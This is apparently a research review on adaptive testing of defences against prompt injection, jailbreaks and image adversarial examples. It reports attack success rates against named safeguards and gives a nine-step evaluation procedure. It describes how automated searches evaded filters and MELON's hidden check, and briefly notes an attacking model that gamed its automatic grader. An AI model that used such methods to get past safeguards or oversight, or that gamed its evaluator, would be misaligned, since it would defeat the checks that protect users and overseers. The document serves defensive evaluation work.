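All their attacks repeat the same loop: propose some candidate texts, score the results, keep the best candidates and use them to propose new ones. They used four versions of it:

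- **Gradients.** GCG uses the model's gradients to suggest changes to tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable and used GCG on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Another language model writes an attack, sees the reply and its score, and tries again, up to five times per session. Training then adjusts the attacking model's parameters to favour whatever scored well.
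- **Search.** The program keeps a pool of past attempts. One language model rewrites promising ones and another grades the results from 1 to 10. Each search can make up to 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 people took part in an online contest.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence. The figures below are for their automated attacks.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success |
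|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | adds a safety instruction found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model to ignore injected instructions | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | does the same for agents | 96% |
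| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | use a separate filter to flag attacks | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | also uses a separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the text disrupts a secret task | every case tested |
| MELON | reruns the agent without the user's request | 95% |

### Results by type of defence

Seven of these defences, all designed against prompt injection, can run on top of the same model, so each can be compared with the model alone, as Croce and colleagues did for image defences. The next table gives the results on AgentDojo for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its second column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed.

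| Defence | Tasks completed | Stored attack | Search | Typical queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

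**Prompting.** Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for stored attacks against the prompting defences. That figure matches the result for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign's model, where the stored attack succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference to either stored or adaptive attacks. Some of the apparent protection therefore came from the underlying model.

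**Training.** MetaSecAlign's designers reported that AgentDojo's stored attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the search raised this to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this result to adversarial training on images, where training with fixed or weak attacks also failed to protect against stronger ones.

**Filters.** An attack has to get past the filter and still fool the model, as with image detectors. The search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which helped it do both. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary workplace messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block genuine ones. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it, so some of that resistance may come from blocking too much.

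**Hidden checks.** Data Sentinel and MELON both depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise the data. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the data, not the user. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked. After Nasr and colleagues added the paper and the code to its input, the search soon found attacks that behaved differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

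The first MELON result shows that an attack can adapt in two ways. An attacker can learn a lot about getting past a defended system by running a search that uses only the system's responses. Knowing the defence's design raised the attack's success rate by another 19 percentage points.

The results for GPT-5 Mini were much less one-sided. The stored attack never succeeded on this model, with or without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped. The search succeeded 75% of the time on the bare model, 47% with Spotlighting and 81% with Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but didn't test this. Spotlighting may have made this model somewhat harder to attack. With 80 test cases, the 28-point drop is unlikely to come from the choice of cases alone, but the search's results vary a lot from run to run, and each case got only one run.

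### People against the search program

Contestants competed for $20,000 in 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. They wrote text for an agent to read, watched what it did and tried again. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the search program on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the program succeeded in 69%. However, this compares one run of the program with up to several hundred people. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, roughly two cases more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program.

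The contestants also had less information than an adaptive attacker should have. They didn't know which model they faced or whether a defence was running, so they could adapt only to what they saw. Their success is strong evidence against the defences, but it doesn't show how well people would do with full knowledge.

The share of contest submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of robustness. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, but Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers. The prizes rewarded short attacks, so someone who had found a working attack would keep submitting shorter versions of it, which raised the success rate.

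### Objections to the study

Real attackers have limited budgets, but Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much computing it takes to break them. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a few days of computing can defeat it. The budgets were also modest in practice. When the search succeeded on AgentDojo, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on a highly successful attack against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash.

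The tests left out measures that a company can take, such as limiting the number of queries or banning suspicious accounts. These measures would help most against an attacker who has to practise on the victim's own system. They would help less if the attacker can practise on another account and then send the finished attack to many people. Google's tests required this kind of reuse, since each attack had to work in conversations that weren't used in the search for it.

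A more serious limitation is that the twelve results can't be used to rank the defences. The defences faced different tasks, models and attacks, and Nasr and colleagues say the numbers aren't necessarily comparable. For example, StruQ's attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, while MELON's had to make an agent carry out a harmful action. The results for a single model are a better guide, but even there a defence may look stronger because the search happened to be poorly suited to attacking it.

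The jailbreak results are open to some doubt because an attacker trained to get a high score may fool the automatic grader instead of the defence. In an early version of the StruQ test, the attacking model could choose the phrase as well as the attack, and it learned to repeat a string many times because models tend to continue repetitions. Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported attacks by hand to rule out such tricks. The AgentDojo results depend less on judgement because a program checks what the agent did.

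Nasr and colleagues also left out a promising kind of defence, in which the system fixes the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, so injected instructions can't change which actions it takes. Their attacks would have been guaranteed to fail against these systems on most of the chosen tasks, and they add that such systems can handle only a limited range of tasks. Because of this omission, the results are weak evidence about defences that restrict what an agent can do.

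### Google's mixed results

Shi and colleagues tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, first with attacks developed on the undefended model and then with adaptive attacks developed against each defence. They used three attack methods, which gave 24 comparisons. The adaptive attack did at least as well in 16 of them and worse in the other eight.

They suspect that something like gradient masking caused the eight exceptions, so a tester should also try attacks developed against the undefended model, as with images.

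A warning placed after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, was an unusually effective defence. With it, the best adaptive attack in the calendar test succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5, compared with 94.6% on Gemini 2.5 without the warning.

Prompting defences failed in the other study, but defending was easier here because the warning named exactly what the attacker was trying to steal. The warning could also stop the assistant from sharing information when the user wants it to. The 6.2% comes from one scenario and one attack method, so a better attack might raise it considerably.

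Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added a paragraph telling models to trust the main task over later text that contradicts it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 26%. Fake-authority attacks succeeded in 23 of 90 attempts without the paragraph and in none with it, but attempts to extract a secret succeeded 18 times out of 45 either way. An instruction can apparently help against the particular trick it describes.

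### More attempts or better attempts?

An adaptive attacker usually makes many attempts, so a high success rate may come from persistence more than from learning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested both factors on an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports that the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team of US and British government testers then developed new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team hadn't used while developing it. The attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces.

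CAISI separately repeated attacks involving five tasks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time while others worked immediately. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters because one task was sending a harmless email and another was stealing and deleting files for ransom.

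Jain and colleagues more directly separated persistence from learning. In their 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker keeps the history of all earlier rounds, while the defender starts afresh each round.

| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
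| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These figures alone don't prove that the attacker learned anything. An attack with a 1% chance of success has a 14% chance of working at least once in 15 independent attempts, which is close to Gemini's result. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while one that had the same number of attempts but couldn't see them failed in all 36, so learning clearly mattered in those scenarios.

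The difference between the first and last rounds may be larger than it would be elsewhere, because Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. The defender's lack of memory also helped the attacker. In another test, letting the defender remember the conversation reduced attack success from 57.4% to 31.5%.

### Layers of safeguards

Companies often combine several defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each let through 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. In general, the share that gets past both is

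$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that get past each filter and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 5.5% instead of 1%.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Without them, a search that combined ready-made sentences got harmful replies 74% of the time. One safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful text, reduced this to 3%. A second reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference.

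A different kind of attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts after each failure, had a 19% success rate against the same safeguard, compared with 3% for the earlier attack. The new attack used a thirtieth of the search budget. Both attacks were adaptive, so one adaptive attack isn't enough to establish how strong a safeguard is.

Another defence used the model's internal activations to score how harmful a prompt was. On ordinary prompts, it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 93% of the time. It blocked none of the attacks, because the search had moved their scores into the harmless range.

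Testing the layers one at a time also underestimated how often attacks got through the whole system, wherever the data were precise enough to tell. It predicted that the system would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the system refused 83%. The models are old and small, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current products, but testers of any layered system should attack the complete system.

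### What developers report in 2026

Some developers now publish success rates for several numbers of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, uses a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
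| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. These large differences suggest real progress in resisting known kinds of attack. The comparison isn't quite even, because the other companies' public models may have run with different safeguards.

However, the results don't come from an adaptive test of these models. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public contests, favouring those that worked on many models. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the contests, because attacks designed for those models make them look worse than the others. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means nobody designed the attacks for the models in the table.

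Gray Swan updates the collection, and the updates seem to affect the results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts as 2.0% when the model came out. The September figure was 4.8%, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test, but the new attacks are the more likely explanation for the increase.

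Fifteen attempts is also a small number for an attack. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 over 200 attempts. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. With extra safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so a single rate for a model can leave out large differences between environments, safeguards and numbers of attempts.

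The contests are the closest thing to a public adaptive test. In one of them, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. One success is a very low threshold when each model faced an average of about 19,000 attempts, and the number of successes differed sharply between models.

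Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A collection of attacks made against older, weaker models therefore tends to underestimate how often a determined attacker could beat a newer one. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% is a good result against attacks made for other models, but attacks developed against Fable 5.1 itself could succeed much more often.

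## Guidance on adaptive evaluation

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for testing defences in 2019, but many of the faulty tests described so far came later and made mistakes it covers. Other researchers have since added a method for designing attacks and automatic checks that show when an attack isn't working. This advice can be ordered into a usable procedure, though researchers disagree about how much surviving it proves about a defence.

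### From a checklist to automatic checks

The checklist has 25 main items, from stating a threat model to trying at least 10,000 random changes per picture. Carlini and colleagues included each item because it would have revealed the flaw in broken evaluations they knew of. They warn against following the list blindly and call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every check, and the network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest then known, did not pass them all.

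Carlini and colleagues also ask designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defence once they finish it. Designers who have worked hard on a defence hope that attacks on it will fail, and a failure caused by a bug in the attack looks the same as one caused by a sound defence.

The checklist is more useful for spotting a bad test than for designing a good attack. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues tried to help with this by describing how they attacked each of the thirteen defences they studied, including the attempts that failed. They first read the paper and code for reasons the defence might fail. They then turned a likely reason into a loss, chose a way to maximise it, and revised both after each attempt. They advise against copying their finished attacks, because many designers had gone wrong by reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence.

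Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated part of the diagnosis. They describe six ways a gradient attack can fail, with a check for each:

| Failure | Check | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | the gradient is zero or the program reports an error | BPDA |
| Erratic loss | the loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 points very close to the picture | average over random runs or nearby points |
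| Lost success | the final picture doesn't fool the model, but an earlier one did | return the best picture found |
| Stopping too soon | the last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | more steps or a different step size |
| Wrong target | the picture fools the attacker's stand-in but not the real defence | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Stuck attack | the attack fails even with no bound | a different loss |

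The "lost success" failure was new, and it affected the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries. If PGD produced a misclassified image at step 60 but a correctly classified one at the final step, step 100, these libraries returned the image from step 100.

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven defences, using 100 images for each. The defences kept between 32% and 95% accuracy under the original attacks, and 9% or less under the corrected ones. The 9% was for k-Winners-Take-All, where two of the checks still gave warnings after the corrections. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced that defence's accuracy to almost 0%, so the warnings correctly indicated that the corrected attack was still too weak.

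The checks can also be too strict. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of APGD on six other robust networks, and all six failed the test with unbounded changes on at least some images. They concluded that these evaluations were unreliable. But better attacks have lowered the scores of most adversarially trained networks only slightly, so an attack can get stuck when very large changes are allowed and still give nearly the right robust accuracy at 8/255.

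Official guidance is more general. In its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards agency NIST (2025) says that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it, but acknowledges that this is often difficult and slow. CAISI, part of NIST, says that tests of AI agents "need to be adaptive". The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has proposed a five-step process for testing safeguards against misuse, and expects to update the process as the field changes.

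*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more specific protocol for defences that check an agent's actions against fixed rules. The attacker knows the rules, and the tester also measures how much useful work the agent still does and how often it asks the user for approval. The protocol sets out in advance what each result would mean, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

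#### How many designers test adaptively?

The best recent count of defence papers that consider adaptive attackers concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and triggers later. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Yet the reviewers write in their introduction that designers "almost never" test against attackers who know the defence. The 58% may include papers that considered such an attacker without properly testing against one.

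No similar recent survey seems to exist for adversarial examples, and the estimate of "nearly all" by Tramèr and colleagues dates from 2020. Such a count is also a poor measure of quality, since almost all of the thirteen defences they examined came with an adaptive test that missed the weakness.

### One procedure in nine steps

The order matters because a later step can't correct a mistake in an earlier one. For example, running an attack for a thousand extra iterations won't help if it maximises the wrong loss.

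1. Fix the threat model and the defence. Write down what the attacker may change, know and do, and then stop adjusting the defence. A designer who keeps adjusting it after seeing the attack results may fit it to those particular attacks. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it with queries. Fresh random noise qualifies. A fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the real outputs with the expected ones.

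2. Run a standard ensemble as a minimum. AutoAttack is cheap, catches careless mistakes and gives a figure that others can reproduce. If it already breaks the defence, nobody needs to design anything new.

3. Find the part the defence relies on. Remove the components one at a time and attack what is left, including the bare network. If the model still looks robust without the part that should protect it, either the protection comes from somewhere else or the attack isn't working.

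4. Choose a loss that matches the decision rule. A higher loss should always mean that the attack is closer to a wrong final answer, after any vote, detector or conversion of labels. It often helps to aim at each wrong class in turn, because "make this class win" is easier to write as a formula than "make the right class lose".

5. Obtain true gradients, or justify the stand-in. To check a gradient, freeze the random choices, move the picture a tiny distance along it, and see whether the loss rises by about the predicted amount. To check BPDA with the identity function, compare the pictures before and after the step it replaces. When Tramèr and colleagues did this for one version of ME-Net, they found that its output looked like the picture with missing pixels, not like the original.

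6. Raise the steps, restarts and random samples until the result stops changing. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and using at least ten random starts. At 8/255, gradient attacks usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. A planted-example test can then show whether the attack finds adversarial examples that certainly exist.

7. Add gradient-free and transfer attacks. These fail for different reasons from gradient attacks, so they can reveal bad gradients. If they break pictures that the main attack missed, go back to step 5. Good sources for transferred examples are the same network without the defence and an adversarially trained network. Gradient-free attacks tend to do badly against random defences, so their failure there means little.

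8. Save the adversarial examples and check them with a separate script, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. An attack that breaks the rules by mistake is as misleading as a weak one.

9. Report the worst case for each input, along with the clean accuracy, the scoring rule for random defences and all the attack settings. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of nearly identical attacks.

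For a real product, the threat model should also reflect what attackers do. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake web pages that steal passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector was unsure about. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing gradients, and few such changes stay within a bound of 8/255.

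### A worked plan for an invented defence

Suppose a new CIFAR-10 defence adds random noise to each image, runs a learned denoiser D once, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier f. The noise has standard deviation σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 64 on a scale of 0 to 255. The designers claim 65% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 on a single run.

Everything in this defence has a usable derivative, so the attacker doesn't need a stand-in. With k random noise patterns z₁, …, z_k, the basic attack follows the gradient

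$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f(D(x+\sigma z_i)),\,y\big)$$

The plan would be as follows:

| Step | What to do | Result that points to a failed attack or a faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat model | let the attacker know D, f and σ, but not the noise of each run | the tested code has different settings from the defence in the claim |
| 2. Standard ensemble | run AutoAttack's version for random defences, also at a bound of half the pixel range | accuracy at the large bound stays above 10%, although the attacker could turn every picture grey |
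| 3. Key part | attack f alone, then the whole defence with one frozen noise pattern | many pictures survive with the noise frozen |
| 4. Loss | average the logits over the noise and aim at each of the nine wrong classes | the loss keeps rising but the label on fresh runs stays right |
| 5. Gradients | differentiate through D, and run BPDA for comparison | BPDA does better than the true gradient |
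| 6. Computation | keep doubling the steps and noise patterns | accuracy is still falling when the test ends |
| 7. Other attacks | try Square Attack with averaging, and examples made on f and through another denoiser | these break many pictures that the main attack missed |
| 8. Separate check | reload the pictures, measure the changes and use fresh noise | changes exceed 8 levels, or accuracy is much higher with fresh noise |
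| 9. Worst case | combine the attacks picture by picture | the combined accuracy is far below that of the best single attack |

The frozen-noise test in step 3 is especially useful. With the noise frozen, the defence is a differentiable network without adversarial training, so PGD should fool it on nearly every image. If PGD fails to do so, randomness in the noise can't be the reason.

Suppose the tester gets these made-up results on 1,000 pictures:

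| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack for random defences | 62% |
| PGD with frozen noise | 48% |
| PGD with frozen noise, after a correction | 1% |
| Full defence, 100 steps with 20 noise patterns | 41% |
| Full defence, 200 steps with 40 | 33% |
| Full defence, 400 steps with 80 | 31% |
| Full defence, 800 steps with 160 | 31% |
| Examples made on f alone | 52% |
| All attacks combined, picture by picture | 30% |

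The 48% is a warning sign, so the tester looks for a bug and finds that the program drew new noise when it computed the gradient. Kassis and colleagues found similar mistakes in attacks on DiffPure. Once the bug is fixed, the attack breaks the frozen version, as expected. Using more gradients then strengthens the full attack up to 32,000 per picture, but using four times as many makes no further difference. The transferred examples are less effective than the main attack, as they should be.

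The tester can now report that robust accuracy is at most about 30%, with a sampling error of about 1.5 points. This is less than half of what the designers claimed. A reader would also want the score of an adversarially trained network of the same size, because 30% is poor at this bound.

### What a certificate would add

NIST names three kinds of defence that have held up under strong attacks: adversarial training, formal verification (which proves properties of a network mathematically) and *randomised smoothing*. Smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. NIST notes that researchers have combined smoothing with a diffusion denoiser and an ordinary classifier. This combination is almost the same as the invented defence, but with a vote added.

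Suppose the winning label comes up with probability p on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no change with a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32.

That guarantee is much smaller than the bound in the designers' claim. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes a change of length √3072 × 8/255, or 1.74. A radius of 0.32 covers changing every value by at most about 1.5 levels. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, the tester could be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95, or about 4.4 levels per value. The certificate therefore provides no lower bound on robust accuracy at 8/255, and the voting version's true robust accuracy could be anywhere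 between zero and its accuracy under the best attack. More noise would widen the radius but also make more labels wrong.

Within its radius, though, the certificate holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, a guarantee that testing can't give. It can also reveal errors in the test, because if an attack stays within R and still changes the vote on a certified picture, there is almost certainly a bug in the attack or the proof.

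Carlini and colleagues also point out that each certificate covers only one picture, so it proves nothing about pictures outside the test set. This certificate also applies only to the vote, not to the single run in the designers' claim. Formal verification avoids random sampling, but it takes a lot of computation, is hard to apply to large networks and supports only some operations. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no current defence for systems that process both images and text satisfactorily combines proofs, practical robustness and scalability.

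### Disputes over the evidence

#### Comparable results or strong attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues want papers to base their main evaluation solely on adaptive attacks and move standard attacks to an appendix, because someone can always build a weak defence that stops any particular known attack. But adaptive results are hard to compare. If an expert spends a month reducing one defence to 30% accuracy and a student spends a day reducing another to 40%, nobody can say which defence is better.

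NIST says results are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that public leaderboards made evaluations more reliable, partly by excluding defences that were hard to test. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update language models without announcing it, so a later tester may not be attacking the same model. They recommend studying narrow, well-defined problems to make scientific progress, but accept less precise demonstrations when the aim is to expose a real danger.

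A paper should report both standard and adaptive scores because they serve different purposes. Standard scores can be used to rank similar networks on which the attack is known to work well. A claim that an unusual defence is robust should be judged by its adaptive score. RobustBench already combines the two in roughly this way.

#### How much computation is enough?

Carlini and colleagues imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker and note that hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. But testers have budgets, and attacking a purifier or a large language model can use them up quickly. Stopping when doubling the number of steps no longer helps is a reasonable rule, although an attack can also stop improving because it is stuck. A tester who runs out of money before the curve of attack success against steps levels off should publish the curve and call the result preliminary.

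#### Who should attack?

Designers know their defence best and can test it before anyone relies on it, but they have the least incentive to break it. Outsiders have more incentive, but there are too few of them. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted about one re-evaluation paper for every ten papers proposing defences. Outsiders also spend much of their time getting the defence to run. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as attacking them, which is a strong argument for publishing code, trained models and a one-line command that runs the whole defence.

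*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* predicted in February 2025 that high costs would make outside tests of language-model defences rare. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve such defences that October, so the prediction was at least partly wrong, but few teams have the resources for a study of that size. Nasr and colleagues also think a thorough test of a language model should include human attackers. OpenAI has since trained a model to attack its other models, but *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that people may still find kinds of attack the model misses.

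Companies can pay for teams and contests, but they also choose what to test and what to publish. Their results still have value. For example, Shi and colleagues reported very high attack success rates against Google's own models. The best arrangement is probably for designers to attack their own defenses first and publish everything, and then for someone who is rewarded for success to attack them.

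#### Is a failed attack evidence?

It is, but its weight depends on how good the attack is at breaking bad defences. Let s be the probability, before the test, that a robustness claim is true, and q the probability that the attack would expose a false one. If the attack never succeeds against a true claim, then after a failed attack the claim is true with probability

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)(1-q)}$$

Given the record of past defences, suppose s is 10%. If the attack exposes half of all false claims, its failure raises the probability to only 18%. If it exposes 99% of them, the probability rises to 92%. Nobody knows q exactly, but a tester can estimate it by running the attack on defences that others have already broken, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for any new attack. Pintor and colleagues' checks also help, although the researchers warn that a better attack may still succeed when the checks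 find no problem.

Tramèr and colleagues had to make this kind of judgement about asymmetrical adversarial training, which kept 37% accuracy under their best attack. They thought they couldn't lower it much further, for four reasons. The defence was simple and had no obvious way to mask gradients. Their attack was also simple, which made mistakes less likely. Doubling the attack's steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Changing a picture to raise a detector's score produced a recognisable object, as it does with other robust networks.

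The first three are still good reasons. The fourth now looks weak, because Ensemble Everything Everywhere also produced recognisable objects and had little robustness.
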